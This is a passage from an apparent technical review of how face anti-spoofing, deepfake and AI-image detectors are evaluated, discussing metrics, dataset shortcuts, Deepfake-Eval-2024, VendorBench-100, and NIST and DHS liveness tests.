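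Both kinds of figure are legitimate. EER measures how well the scores separate the classes once somebody has found a good threshold, and HTER at the source threshold measures how the detector performs on the first day of use. But if a table lists both under one heading, a detector with a threshold from the test set could score better than a superior detector with a threshold from the training set.

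AUC and EER are partly defensible because buyers can adjust the threshold. A bank, for example, can reset it using only live faces from its own customers. The useful figure is then the share of attacks caught at that threshold, and a high AUC does not guarantee a high share. SA-FAS has an AUC of 92.1% on MSU-MFSD over the last ten epochs, but its true positive rate is 55.7% at a false positive rate of 5%. If "positive" means an attack here, as the paper's labels suggest, the system misses 44% of attacks at a threshold that rejects 5% of genuine customers. AUC is higher because it also averages over thresholds that no bank would use, such as those that reject half of all customers.

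Some published AUCs seem to depend on a single threshold, although AUC is normally independent of the threshold. In the cross-dataset comparison by Tu and colleagues, each method's AUC equals 100% minus its HTER in every test. The AUC was probably calculated from the detector's decisions at one threshold instead of from its scores, in which case it adds no information to the HTER.

Detectors of generated images have the same problem. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) plots balanced accuracy, which is 100% minus HTER, against the threshold for several datasets of real photographs. Among the detectors shown, only the paper's own method peaks at similar thresholds across datasets. The best threshold for each rival depends on the dataset. A website that receives photographs from many sources has to use one threshold for all of them, so it could not match an accuracy computed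 at each dataset's own best threshold.

### Four results are a small sample

Over the last ten epochs, SA-FAS has HTERs of 14.4% on MSU-MFSD, 19.4% on CASIA-FASD, 11.5% on Replay-Attack and 11.3% on OULU-NPU. The mean is 14.1% and the standard deviation 3.8 points, so the standard error of the mean is 3.8/√4, or 1.9 points. With only four values, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors in each direction:

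14.1% ± 3.18 × 1.9 = 14.1% ± 6.0, or about 8% to 20%

A detector at one end of that range would be much more useful to a customer than one at the other. The calculation also assumes that the results are roughly normally distributed and, like the interval in the previous section, treats a convenience sample as a random one, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable, because a dataset that is difficult for one method is usually difficult for the other. Over the last ten epochs, GAC-FAS improves on SA-FAS by 1.4 points on OULU-NPU, 2.1 on MSU-MFSD and 4.0 on CASIA-FASD, but is 1.0 point worse on Replay-Attack. The mean improvement is 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 4.9, so we can't tell from these four tests which method would be better on a fifth dataset. The best-snapshot scores, which are selected on the test set, give an interval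 from 0.1 to 2.5. Because that interval excludes zero, the selection makes GAC-FAS's advantage look established when it isn't.

If the differences kept the same scatter, it would take about ten target datasets to establish an improvement of 1.6 points. Zhang and colleagues' eleven-dataset test has that many targets, although several resemble one another. *Advancing Cross-Domain Generalizability in Face Anti-Spoofing* (2024) instead trains on all four MICO datasets together and tests on CelebA-Spoof and SiW-Mv2, to check how far the conventional scores can be trusted. It also adds measures of bias and variance to HTER and AUC. This at least tests the kind of detector a vendor would build from the available data.

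Researchers may claim only an improvement on the standard benchmark, which requires no interval over datasets. But that claim is of little interest to a buyer, who will use the detector somewhere else.

### Accidental differences between the classes

A cross-dataset test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the target dataset. Sometimes the shortcut works there too, because different research groups collected their data in the same careless way.

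The clearest evidence comes from generated images. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) point out that in many datasets, real and generated pictures differ in JPEG compression and image size. They showed with GenImage, a large collection of photographs and generated images, that detectors learn these differences. Removing the differences made the detectors considerably more robust to JPEG compression and significantly changed their results on images from other generators, so the earlier scores had partly measured how the files were saved.

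In an extreme case, every photograph is a JPEG and every generated picture is in a lossless format. A detector could make no errors by looking for the faint 8-by-8 block pattern that JPEG leaves and calling a picture real if it finds one. It would also pass a test on a new generator, as long as the researchers saved that generator's pictures losslessly. On a website that converts every upload to JPEG, the detector would accept every fake, and its HTER would rise from 0% to 50% even though the photographs and generators were the same.

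Researchers can fix this particular fault. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) tests on a much smaller version of GenImage, with 5,000 real and 5,000 fake images, in which the fakes are JPEGs of about the same quality as the photographs. The paper also uses a dataset that stores both classes uncompressed, so a detector cannot rely on JPEG traces. It includes fakes generated from automatic descriptions of real photographs, because a detector could otherwise learn to identify fakes by their subject matter, such as dragons rather than car parks. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* reports its AUCs separately for datasets with compressed and uncompressed photographs, which is a simpler precaution.

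Such repairs deal only with the accidental patterns that somebody has noticed, and face datasets have their own. In Replay-Attack, some attackers held the photo or screen by hand and others fixed it to a support, and Tu and colleagues used only the fixed ones. A detector that analyses video could score well on those by learning to associate attacks with a motionless photo or screen, and it would then accept one that moves in an attacker's hand.

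### Old attacks, repeated use and pretraining

The attacks in MICO are between nine and fourteen years old. Replay-Attack uses two devices to display attacks, and one is an iPhone 3GS, whose screen has 163 pixels per inch. Current phones commonly have more than 400. Tu and colleagues report that the MSU-MFSD videos have resolutions of 640 × 480 and 720 × 480 pixels, far below that of a current phone. For the reasons explained in the moiré example, a low-resolution screen filmed by a low-resolution camera leaves different traces than a high-resolution screen and camera do.

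Old attacks are still worth testing because printed photos and ordinary screens remain the cheapest way to attack a face check. A detector that misses them has a serious fault, but passing the test shows much less. GAC-FAS has an average AUC of 97.2% on MICO, but Le and Woo report 89.3% on the three-dimensional attacks in CelebA-Spoof when the detector was trained on three of the MICO datasets. Both the attack type and the recording conditions changed, so the drop can't be attributed to either one alone, but a buyer who knew only the MICO score would not have expected it.

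Researchers have also tested a long series of methods on the same four datasets. The main comparison by Le and Woo lists 17 methods, and a new method usually gets published because it beats the previous ones. Suppose that 20 methods all have a true HTER of 10%, and that chance gives each published average a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 would appear to have an HTER of about 6.3%. This can happen without any cheating, because journals and readers favor the methods with the best scores.

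Evidence suggests that repeated use of a test set does less damage than one might fear. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images using the original procedure for ImageNet, the most heavily used photo benchmark of its time. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept nearly the same order, and those that had improved most on the old images had also improved on the new ones. If researchers had only fitted their models to the old test set, the improvements should have disappeared. But this result may not carry over to MICO, which has 190 people and a convention of choosing the best epoch on the test data, whereas ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes.

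MICO is also becoming too easy for its scores to distinguish the best methods from one another. The benchmark by Feng and colleagues lists three detectors with average HTERs between 1.3% and 3.0%, and one of them, I-FAS, has an HTER of 0.04% on CASIA-FASD. Zhang and colleagues moved their results on the four MICO datasets to the supplement and used the eleven-dataset test for their main comparison.

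All three of those detectors use the image encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. OpenAI did not release that collection, so outsiders can't check whether it overlaps with a test set. Research groups distribute most face PAD datasets on request, so the collection is unlikely to contain a whole dataset, although sample frames appear in published papers. Overlap is more plausible for CelebA-Spoof, because its live faces are celebrity photographs from an older web collection. Its creators made the attacks themselves, so a model's web pretraining data may include many of the live faces and none of the attacks. A detector built on that model could then learn to classify pictures as bona fide because they resemble the pretraining data. No result cited here shows that this happens, but comparing BPCER on the old photographs with BPCER on new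 ones of the same kind could test for it.

A score is even harder to interpret when the training data are secret. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) tests a detector, MDFAS, whose training set is unknown, and finds an APCER between 1% and 4%, depending on the test set. If the training data included one of those test sets, the result for that set is not a cross-dataset score. The paper also tests a model built for domain generalization whose training data are known, and finds limited robustness on unfamiliar domains.

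### Do the tests at least rank detectors correctly?

Cross-dataset tests are useful because they are cheap and reveal many failures. Anyone with the datasets and a graphics card can run one in a day, and a detector that fails on a printed photo from 2012 does not need an expensive trial with masks. When the aim is to rule out weak detectors, it hardly matters that the error rate would be different elsewhere. A stronger argument for the tests is that they also rank detectors correctly, so the one with the lowest error on MICO will probably be the best choice for the bank, even if its error at the bank is three times as high.

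The best-known support for this idea is *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), in which John Miller and colleagues compared the accuracy of many models on familiar and shifted data. The shifts included new versions of standard photo tests, satellite images from other years, and wildlife cameras in new locations. When they plotted one accuracy against the other on a suitable scale, the models usually fell close to a straight line. Accuracy dropped after the shift, but models that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data, largely regardless of their design or how long they had trained.

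Such a line appears when a shift weakens all detectors in the same proportion. Suppose one detector's scores separate live faces from attacks by 3 standard deviations and another's by 4. With the threshold halfway between the classes, their error rates are 6.7% and 2.3%. If a worse camera halves both separations, the error rates rise to 22.7% and 15.9%, and the second detector is still better.

The order can reverse when the detectors rely on different evidence, as the resolution and skin-texture detectors did in the example of shortcut learning. Miller and colleagues found exceptions, such as slides of tissue from different hospitals, where the relationship between accuracy before and after the shift was much weaker. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (2022), Damien Teney and colleagues found real datasets on which the models with higher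 accuracy on familiar data did worse after the shift. They argue that earlier studies could miss such cases by examining too narrow a selection of models.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue that a strong positive correlation between accuracy on the original and shifted data may mean that a benchmark does not test for shortcuts. If the shift broke the shortcuts, models that depend on them should fall behind, and the strong correlation should not appear. If they are right, a PAD benchmark on which the ranking of models never changed would give reason for suspicion as well as confidence.

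Face PAD results give the ranking claim some support. The tables by Feng and colleagues include eight methods with scores for training on three datasets and for training on only two. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship) is 0.76 with CASIA-FASD as the target and 0.98 with OULU-NPU. The order of the methods therefore stays similar despite a large change in the training data. But both sets of scores come from the same test images, so this doesn't show that the order would stay similar with a different target.

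Another of their experiments does change the target. They trained detectors from 15 pretrained models under the same conditions and reported each detector's AUC on the four datasets. The rank correlation between scores on any two targets is between 0.5 and 0.7. Much of this agreement comes from models that do badly nearly everywhere, such as DeiT-tiny, with AUCs of 69% on CASIA-FASD and 68% on Replay-Attack. (Two of the weaker models have identical scores on two targets, which may be a copying error.) For the seven models with the highest averages, the correlations range from −0.8 to 0.3. Selecting models by their average lowers these correlations somewhat, but it is still hard in practice to choose among the strong models from their scores on one target. CLIP ranks first of the 15 on MSU-MFSD and eleventh on CASIA-FASD, while a standard vision transformer, ViT-B, ranks first on Replay-Attack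 and twelfth on MSU-MFSD.

New attack types can also change how detectors rank, as they did in the iris experiments by Boyd and colleagues. None of the studies of accuracy on the line included an attacker who looks for each detector's weakest point. They used images from satellites and wildlife cameras, which nobody had designed to fool a model.

A buyer can reasonably use a public cross-dataset test to drop candidates such as DeiT-tiny. To choose among the rest, the buyer would learn more from a smaller test that uses the phones its customers own, recent screens and a few good masks, with the threshold fixed in advance.

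## How do deepfake and synthetic-image detectors perform on media in circulation?

The forgeries that matter are already on social media, so testers of forgery detectors don't have to simulate deployment. They can collect posts, find out which are fake, and run detectors on the files as users saw them, after editing and recompression. It is hard to decide what to collect and to establish what is genuine.

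### Collecting and labelling Deepfake-Eval-2024

The main test of this kind is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Most of the team worked at TrueMedia.org, a non-profit whose free website let people submit suspicious files or links. Journalists and fact-checkers used it from April 2024, and the general public from September. The team combined these submissions with posts on X that Community Notes, the platform's user-written corrections, had flagged as possibly manipulated. Earlier collections came mostly from searches for posts labelled "deepfake", which find forgeries that someone has already admitted to.

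The collection has 2,036 videos (964 fake) and 1,975 images (1,208 fake). The team removed duplicates and anything without a photorealistic face, so the results don't cover items such as a fake picture of an empty burning building.

Three experienced analysts and four research interns labelled the items. They searched for the original of each item, consulted fact-checking organisations, and looked for visible signs of generation. When they found no reliable source, they labelled an image fake if it showed at least three such signs, such as waxy skin, merged fingers and misspelled text. They labelled face swaps from 2023 or later as fake and older ones as "unknown", because people used to make many swaps by hand. They left all "unknown" items out of the test.

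The head of the labelling team then checked a random tenth of the items and disagreed with the first label for 6.6% of videos and 9% of images. Most of these disagreements were about whether an item was "unknown". One person labelled the item "real" and the other "fake" for only 2.1% of videos and no images.

Chandra and colleagues infer that a detector should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy. This doesn't quite follow, because two people using the same checklist can agree on a wrong label. The people labeling the media could also search the web for the original, whereas a detector has only the file. The test may also have excluded the best forgeries, because under the checklist a fake with no visible flaws and no fact-check would have been labeled "unknown".

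### Free detectors on the 2024 media

The team tested three video detectors and three image detectors with public code and trained models. They also ran each detector on the datasets from its original paper to get a baseline for comparison. UFD, which Ojha, Li and Lee proposed as a remedy for the GAN-trained detector described earlier, adds a single trained layer to CLIP. NPR relies on traces that generators leave among neighbouring pixels when they enlarge an image. Two of the six detectors, DistilDIRE and Styleflow, share authors with the benchmark, but neither did well.

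| Detector | AUC, original test data | AUC, 2024 media | Fakes missed | Genuine items flagged | AUC after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 50% | 31% | 0.82 |
| FTCN (video) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 66% | 33% | 0.71 |
| Styleflow (video) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 56% | 39% | 0.56 |
| UFD (image) | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.1% | 99% | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE (image) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 13% | 83% | 0.56 |
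| NPR (image) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 71% | 22% | 0.73 or 0.55 |

Five of the six detectors have AUCs close to 0.50, the value for random guessing. UFD and NPR have similar AUCs, but UFD flagged nearly every genuine picture as fake, while NPR missed most of the fakes.

Some figures in the paper's text don't match its tables. The text gives the highest AUC of any free detector as 0.58, which is an audio detector's score, but GenConViT scores 0.63. It reports an average fall in AUC of 50% for video, but the three falls are 34%, 43% and 46% of the original value, an average of 41%. The 45% it reports for images is correct. It also reports an average gain of 57.6% from fine-tuning for video, but the tables give about 27%.

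All three figures are correct if GenConViT's AUC is 0.37 instead of 0.63. Since 0.37 is 1 − 0.63, the team most likely interpreted GenConViT's scores backwards in an early draft, then corrected the table but not the text. A later version of the paper, which adds two detectors that analyse picture and sound together, still gives 0.58 and 50%. The error changes the size of the fall but not the conclusion, because 0.63 is also far too low for practical use.

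### Commercial detectors

Chandra and colleagues also tested 14 commercial models for video and images, in the versions available in December 2024. The models came from partners of TrueMedia.org, such as Hive, Reality Defender and Sensity AI. These companies did not see the test data. Their contracts prevented the team from publishing which product got which score. Because each query cost money, the team ran every model on part of the collection and only the best three for each medium on all of it.

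The best video model had an accuracy of 78% and an AUC of 0.79, while the best image model had 82% and 0.90. Based on the reported precision and recall, the video model missed 23% of the fakes and flagged about 21% of the genuine videos. The image model missed 29% of the fakes but flagged only about 1% of the genuine pictures. A fact-checker could take a flag from the image model seriously but would still have to examine everything it passed. Neither a flag nor a pass from the video model would be strong evidence.

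Another image model, listed in the supplement, had an accuracy of 86%. It missed 21% of the fakes and flagged about 4% of the genuine pictures as fake. Its AUC is slightly lower, at 0.88, which may be why it isn't described as the best in the main text. No commercial model reached 90% accuracy.

A customer who buys without testing may not get the best model. The third-ranked video model had an accuracy of 59% and an AUC of 0.64, about the same as the free model GenConViT. Unlike the scores in NIST's face test, these scores also exclude any file that a detector could not process, for instance because too few frames contained a face.

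### How much fine-tuning recovers

Chandra and colleagues fine-tuned the free detectors (trained the finished models further) on 60% of the collection and tested them on the other 40%. GenConViT's accuracy rose from 60% to 75%, close to the best commercial model. The image detectors improved much less. UFD ended up labeling every picture fake, which gave it an accuracy of 63% because most of the pictures are fake. NPR's accuracy is 69% in the main table but 58% in the supplement. If the supplement is right, fine-tuning barely improved the image detectors.

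The fine-tuned scores also somewhat overstate how well a detector would perform on future forgeries. The training and test data come from the same year and the same sources, so both can include forgeries made with the same generators, and perhaps depicting the same politicians. A detector updated in January cannot be trained on a similar sample of the forgeries that will appear in June.

The clearest evidence of a distribution shift comes from videos that appeared to be made by diffusion models such as OpenAI's Sora. Before fine-tuning, GenConViT and FTCN were on average 21.3% less accurate on these than on other videos. After fine-tuning on a collection that included some of them, the gap was 5.4%. The detectors had therefore mainly lacked examples, and diffusion videos are not inherently much harder to detect. Some of the original gap, though, arose because all these videos are fakes, and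 both detectors missed at least half of all fakes before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning did not help with every kind of forgery. On videos where the forger had altered something other than a face, such as an object or the location, accuracy was 17.4% lower than on other videos before fine-tuning and 35.5% lower afterwards. Most video detectors are built on the assumption that any forgery is in the face, and training them on more examples doesn't change that. Videos that mix real and forged faces also remained difficult, though the accuracy gap narrowed from 31% to 17%.

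### The reanalysis of the image results

Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) suspected that the weak image results had more to do with training than with the detectors. Their paper, *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, starts from the approach behind UFD, a simple classifier on top of a general-purpose image model, and uses the benchmark's own training and test split. They compared 54 combinations of network, pretraining and learning rate on 116 images held out from the training data, then ran the best version of each of three networks on the 789 test images.

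Two of the networks reached 81% accuracy and the third 79%, compared with 63% in the original report. The best network had an AUC of 0.89 and could detect more than 30% of the fakes without flagging any of the roughly 300 genuine test pictures. Its accuracy on the 116 images used for selection was 84.6%, which was probably inflated because the network was chosen as the best of 54 attempts.

The 18-point improvement overstates the gain, because the 63% came from a detector that called everything fake. Castaneda and colleagues also did more than retune UFD, which keeps the general-purpose model fixed and trains only the last layer. They trained the whole network because it worked better in their preliminary experiments. Their result shows that a well-trained open detector can do far better than the original report suggested, but not that UFD itself can.

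The gap between free and commercial image detectors therefore came partly from poor training. With 789 test images, an accuracy of 81% has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so it can't be distinguished from the commercial model's 82%. But the comparison favours the students, who trained on 1,161 images from the same collection, while the companies had seen none of it. The reanalysis doesn't change the most important result, NPR's fall from 0.98 to 0.53. NPR had never been trained on these images, just as a downloaded detector won't have been trained on the images its user checks.

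### Why flagged media are harder than average

People submitted items to TrueMedia.org because they could not tell whether the items were genuine, so the error rates apply to doubtful items. Suppose a detector errs on 30% of doubtful videos and 2% of ordinary ones, and one video in a hundred is doubtful. A platform that scans every upload would see an error rate of 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.3%, while a fact-checker who receives only doubtful videos would see 30%.

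Results from one detector suggest that performance can differ greatly between two collections of social-media pictures. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) of BitMind test their company's own detector on 19 public datasets. One is WildRF, a set of pictures from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook. With the threshold set so that the detector flags 1% of genuine pictures, it caught between 96% and 99% of the fakes from the three platforms. On the images in Deepfake-Eval-2024, it caught 58% at the same false-alarm rate. The collections also differ in age, subject and labelling, so the selection of items may explain only part of the gap. Still, a buyer who saw only one of the two results would badly misjudge the product.

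### Political forgeries and pictures that fool people

Researchers at Purdue University maintain a database of political deepfakes that have circulated on social media, mostly in the United States. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin et al., 2025) uses 232 images and 173 videos from it, posted between 2018 and September 2025. News media or fact-checkers had checked each item, and annotators and experts had labeled it. The database also includes genuine pictures that somebody had falsely called deepfakes, so a detector that flags one of these supports a false accusation.

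The best detector from academia or government had an AUC of 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos. The free detectors in Deepfake-Eval-2024 did worse, but they were different detectors tested on different material. Paid tools generally did better than free ones. Lin and colleagues still conclude that every detector they tested struggled with these forgeries, especially on video. They add that carefully adjusting the threshold can improve accuracy but takes more expertise than an average user has.

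A comparison of coarse and fine detail showed that both the fake and the genuine pictures in the political database differ from laboratory data. One common source of genuine faces for training is a set of sharp portraits at 1024 × 1024 pixels. In the political database, 87% of the images are at 480p or 720p, and many have been heavily compressed. Both classes therefore differ from the training data of a detector trained on the portraits, and adding new fakes to that data would correct the mismatch only for the fakes.

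Shilin Yan and colleagues introduced the Chameleon image set in *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection*. The set consists of pictures from online communities, with a focus on generated images that people mistake for photographs. According to Miyachi and Uys, the best published method reaches an accuracy of about 65% on it. They have no result for their own product because they were still waiting for permission to use the set.

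Chameleon is as unrepresentative of ordinary uploads as Deepfake-Eval-2024, because people choose its images for their ability to deceive. But detectors are most useful for these fakes, since people can spot clumsy ones without help. The 65% accuracy can't be compared directly with the commercial image model's 82%, because accuracy depends on the proportion of fakes in each set.

### Named products in 2026

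Deepfake-Eval-2024 anonymizes its commercial results, so buyers could learn little from it about particular products. *VendorBench-100*, by Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), names the products. Its authors all list university or college affiliations in Portugal and India. They ran five commercial services, seven general-purpose models that accept images, and 24 free detectors on the same 100 images, and counted any score of at least 0.5 as "fake".

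Each of the 100 images was chosen to be difficult, so the set is not a representative sample of media in circulation. It includes images from face-swap apps, stills from generated videos, photographs edited on a phone, and frames from older research datasets. Seventy-nine images are fake, and 78 of the 100 measure at most 256 pixels on their longer side. The table lists all five commercial services, the free detector with the highest AUC (DRCT), and the general-purpose model with the highest AUC (Claude Opus 4.8).

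| System | AUC | Fakes missed | Genuine pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 0.98 | 1% | 3 of 21 |
| TruthScan | 0.92 | 65% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 0.90 | 70% | 0 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 0.89 | 16% | 2 of 21 |
| Sightengine | 0.70 | 75% | 0 of 21 |
| DRCT | 0.87 | 65% | 2 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.79 | 65% | 0 of 21 |

The commercial detectors Hive and Reality Defender ranked fakes above genuine pictures about equally well, but Hive missed 70% of the fakes at its default threshold of 0.5, while Reality Defender missed 16%. As in the earlier examples, Hive's threshold was misplaced. A customer with a few hundred labelled pictures could lower it and catch many more fakes.

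The false-alarm figures are too uncertain to guide a purchase. A product that flagged none of the 21 genuine pictures could still flag up to 13% in the long run, at 95% confidence. For Neural Defend, which flagged three, the range is about 3% to 36%. Each system was run only once, on images chosen by hand, so a different hundred images could change the ranking. The paper describes the set as a stress test, not as an estimate of accuracy in use.

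Accuracy would have been a poor measure on this set, since a program that calls everything fake scores 79%. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model, came close to doing that, flagging all 21 genuine pictures as fake and still reaching 71% accuracy. Several of the free detectors ranked images worse than chance, including AIDE, which Yan and colleagues proposed in the Chameleon paper and which had an AUC of 0.39. Deshmukh and colleagues attribute the free detectors' weak results mainly to generators that were missing from the detectors' training data.

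The most recent results on Deepfake-Eval-2024 come from BitMind, which has a commercial interest in them. On the images, its April 2026 detector has an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.90 for the best commercial model of 2024. On 814 of the videos, it has an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.79 for the best 2024 commercial model on the full set. Miyachi and Uys describe the image result as parity and the video result as at most a marginal improvement. Even these descriptions favor the newer detector, because BitMind had sixteen more months to adapt it to the forgeries of 2024.

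BitMind's training data may also overlap with the benchmark, which had been available to researchers since March 2025, because the company trains on large amounts of material from the web. It checked several other test sets for copies of its training data, but the paper does not list Deepfake-Eval-2024 among those checked. BitMind also bases its detectors on entries from an open competition that scores them partly on public benchmarks. If Deepfake-Eval-2024 was one of those benchmarks, the selection would favour detectors that happen to do well on it.

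Miyachi and Uys report that, with false alarms held at 1%, their video detector catches only 24% of the fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024. They also acknowledge that an independent audit of public detection tools found that theirs missed many fakes.

One test used media that cannot have been in the training data. Participants in the competition generated about 16,000 images and 17,000 videos in June and July 2026, more than two months after the company had stopped updating its detectors. At the standard threshold, the detectors caught 92% of the images and 80% of the videos. The test included no genuine media, so it could not measure the false-alarm rate. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, the same video detector at the same threshold flagged 14% of the genuine clips as fake.

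## How do commercial face-spoofing detectors perform in independent tests?

Testers of face presentation attack detection (PAD) have to make the attacks themselves, because the photos and masks that people hold up to a bank's camera do not circulate online as deepfakes do. They also have to decide which phones, rooms and users to include. Howard and colleagues distinguish three kinds of biometric test, which differ in how closely they resemble real use.

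### Technology, scenario and operational tests

A technology test runs algorithms on a fixed set of stored images. It is cheap, and because every algorithm gets the same images, testers can compare dozens of products and repeat the comparison a year later. It can show that a product misses unfamiliar types of attack, as long as the testers keep the images secret. If the images are public, vendors can train on them, and their products then do better in the test than they would in use. It can't show the effect of a camera, lighting condition or user mistake missing from the stored images.

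In a scenario test, volunteers use the system in a staged version of the real application. The testers know who is genuine, and they can change the phone, the lighting or the capture software while keeping everything else the same. This makes a scenario test the best of the three for measuring covariate shift, but it costs more than a technology test and is harder to repeat exactly.

An operational test measures a system in actual use, with the operator's own customers and their many phone models. It is the only kind of test that includes the real proportion of attacks, so no other kind can reveal label shift. However, nobody knows the correct label of every presentation. A successful attacker looks like an honest customer in the records, so the test will undercount missed attacks. Howard and colleagues mention a 2024 operational test by the Center for Identification Technology Research that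 focused on differences between demographic groups.

### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

In what NIST describes as a technology test, Ngan and colleagues in 2023 evaluated 82 algorithms from 45 developers, accepting up to two from each. All were passive, meaning that they analyse a picture or video without asking the user to do anything. Active systems might ask the user to blink or turn his head, or flash coloured lights at the face. The nine categories of attack were all publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for them. The team later disclosed only the categories that several developers detected well.

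The table shows the share of impersonation attacks that the best and tenth-best algorithms missed, with each algorithm's threshold set to reject 1% of bona fide images.

| Attack type | Images | Missed by best algorithm | Missed by tenth-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print or replay, hands and frame visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Print or replay, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% |
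| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 47% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 59% |

Miss rates on type 4 attacks varied widely even among the ten best algorithms, and 73 of the 82 algorithms missed at least 59% of these attacks. No algorithm was good on all types. The best on type 4, cyberlink-002, missed 18% of type 1 attacks, and every other algorithm missed at least 18% of type 4 attacks. A fraudster who knew which type each algorithm detected worst would therefore have had at least an 18% chance of success per attempt against any of them, if his attacks were like NIST's.

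The zoomed pictures show how much some detectors depend on what surrounds the fake face. The ordinary print and replay pictures usually include the edges of the paper or tablet and the subject's hands. The algorithm alice-001 missed none of these attacks, but it isn't among the ten best on the zoomed pictures, so it must have missed about 6% or more of those. An attacker can hide the edges by holding the photo closer to the lens.

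Results also depend on which function a customer buys. All 82 algorithms had a function for detecting impersonation, and 27 also had one for detecting evasion. NIST tested both functions on the same silicone masks. Cyberlink-002 missed 1% of them with its impersonation function and 60% with its evasion function.

Some of the weaknesses are easy to reduce. Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, and the combination beat the best single algorithm in every impersonation category. Combining detectors helps when they make different mistakes. Video also helped some algorithms. With the miss rate held at 1%, kasikornlabs-000 rejected 19% of bona fide users from a still picture and 2% from a video. But kakao-001's miss rate rose from 1% to 4% with video. The comparison included only 79 attack videos, so 3 percentage points amount to two or three videos.

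NIST set each threshold using the bona fide images in the test, so the results don't show how the algorithms would perform at their vendors' default settings. The camera was in a fixed position, and the subjects were cooperative and centred, with neutral expressions. These conditions are easier than those of a selfie taken on a night bus. The algorithms are also more than three years old, so the rankings are of little use to a buyer in 2026.

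### The Department of Homeland Security's tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run two larger programmes that cover the whole process of remote identity checking. The Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) tested six active and 15 passive PAD systems, according to *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* in the trade publication Biometric Update. Its successor, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), tested six active and 12 passive systems. The RIVR results came out in early 2026, and Biometric Update reports them in *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

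| Test | Kind of system | Systems | Met the limit on rejected bona fide users | Stopped every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIVTD | Active | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| RIVTD | Passive | 15 | 9 | 2 |
| RIVR | Active | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| RIVR | Passive | 12 | 8 | 0 |

The improvement among active systems may be partly due to a looser BPCER limit. RIVTD required a BPCER below 3%, while RIVR allowed 5%, at least for active systems.

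The products in RIVTD varied widely in performance. The active systems' BPCER, the share of genuine users they rejected, ranged from 3.5% to 58.6% depending on the product and phone. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that one system missed 88% of the printed photos and screens, which are the cheapest attacks, while the median system missed 2%. The worst passive system rejected 38% of genuine users, and the median one rejected none.

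DHS sorted the attacks into classes A, B and C, in order of increasing sophistication. It counted each of the six active systems once per phone operating system, which gave 12 combinations. Ten met the 3% limit on missed attacks for class A, but only six did for classes B and C. The class A results alone would therefore have overstated how well four of the combinations detect attacks.

Active systems also rejected older users more often: 20% of those aged 46 and over, compared with 9% of those between 18 and 45. An operator whose customers are older than the vendor's test group will therefore get more rejections, even if the phones and attacks are the same. NIST also compared BPCER by race and sex for the passive algorithms it tested. The differences varied by algorithm, and no group was consistently at a disadvantage.

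In these figures, active systems seem better at stopping attacks and passive ones at admitting honest users, but RIVTD tested the two kinds differently. Volunteers used the active systems live, in a scenario test, while the passive systems processed stored pictures, in a technology test. According to Howard and colleagues, those pictures were all well lit and taken under staff supervision. These easier conditions may explain part of the passive systems' advantage with honest users.

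Only two of the 18 systems in RIVR met every threshold. One was a passive system from Paravision, with a BPCER below 0.5% and an APCER of 1.7%. The other was an active system from Idemia Public Security, with a BPCER of 4.8% and an APCER of 3.3%. An active system from Identy.io accepted no attacks, the best result of all 18 according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. However, it rejected 6% of genuine users, one percentage point above the limit.

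The choice between Identy.io's system and Paravision's depends on how much each kind of error costs. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 honest applications and 100 attacks like those in the test. Identy.io's system would stop every attack but reject 6,000 honest people, while Paravision's would reject fewer than 500 and let about two attackers through. On these figures, Identy.io's system is cheaper only if a missed attack costs at least 3,200 times as much as a wrongly rejected customer. That is possible for large bank transfers but unlikely for opening a social-media account.

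DHS publishes the results under aliases, and each vendor decides whether to reveal its alias, so the public claims are selective. Paravision's *Why DHS RIVTD Matters, and What to Ask Your Liveness Vendor* advertises the lowest combined error rate in the earlier test, although the company's APCER of 3.3% was just above the limit. Incode advertises the second-lowest APCER among the passive systems in RIVR, but only Paravision's passive system met the threshold. No vendor has a reason to claim the system that missed 88% of photos and screens, so a customer may be using it without knowing.

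### Dim light and automatic selfies

Howard and colleagues (2026) tested how well passive systems cope with conditions that RIVTD left out. In September 2024, they photographed 634 paid volunteers with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, in three scenarios:

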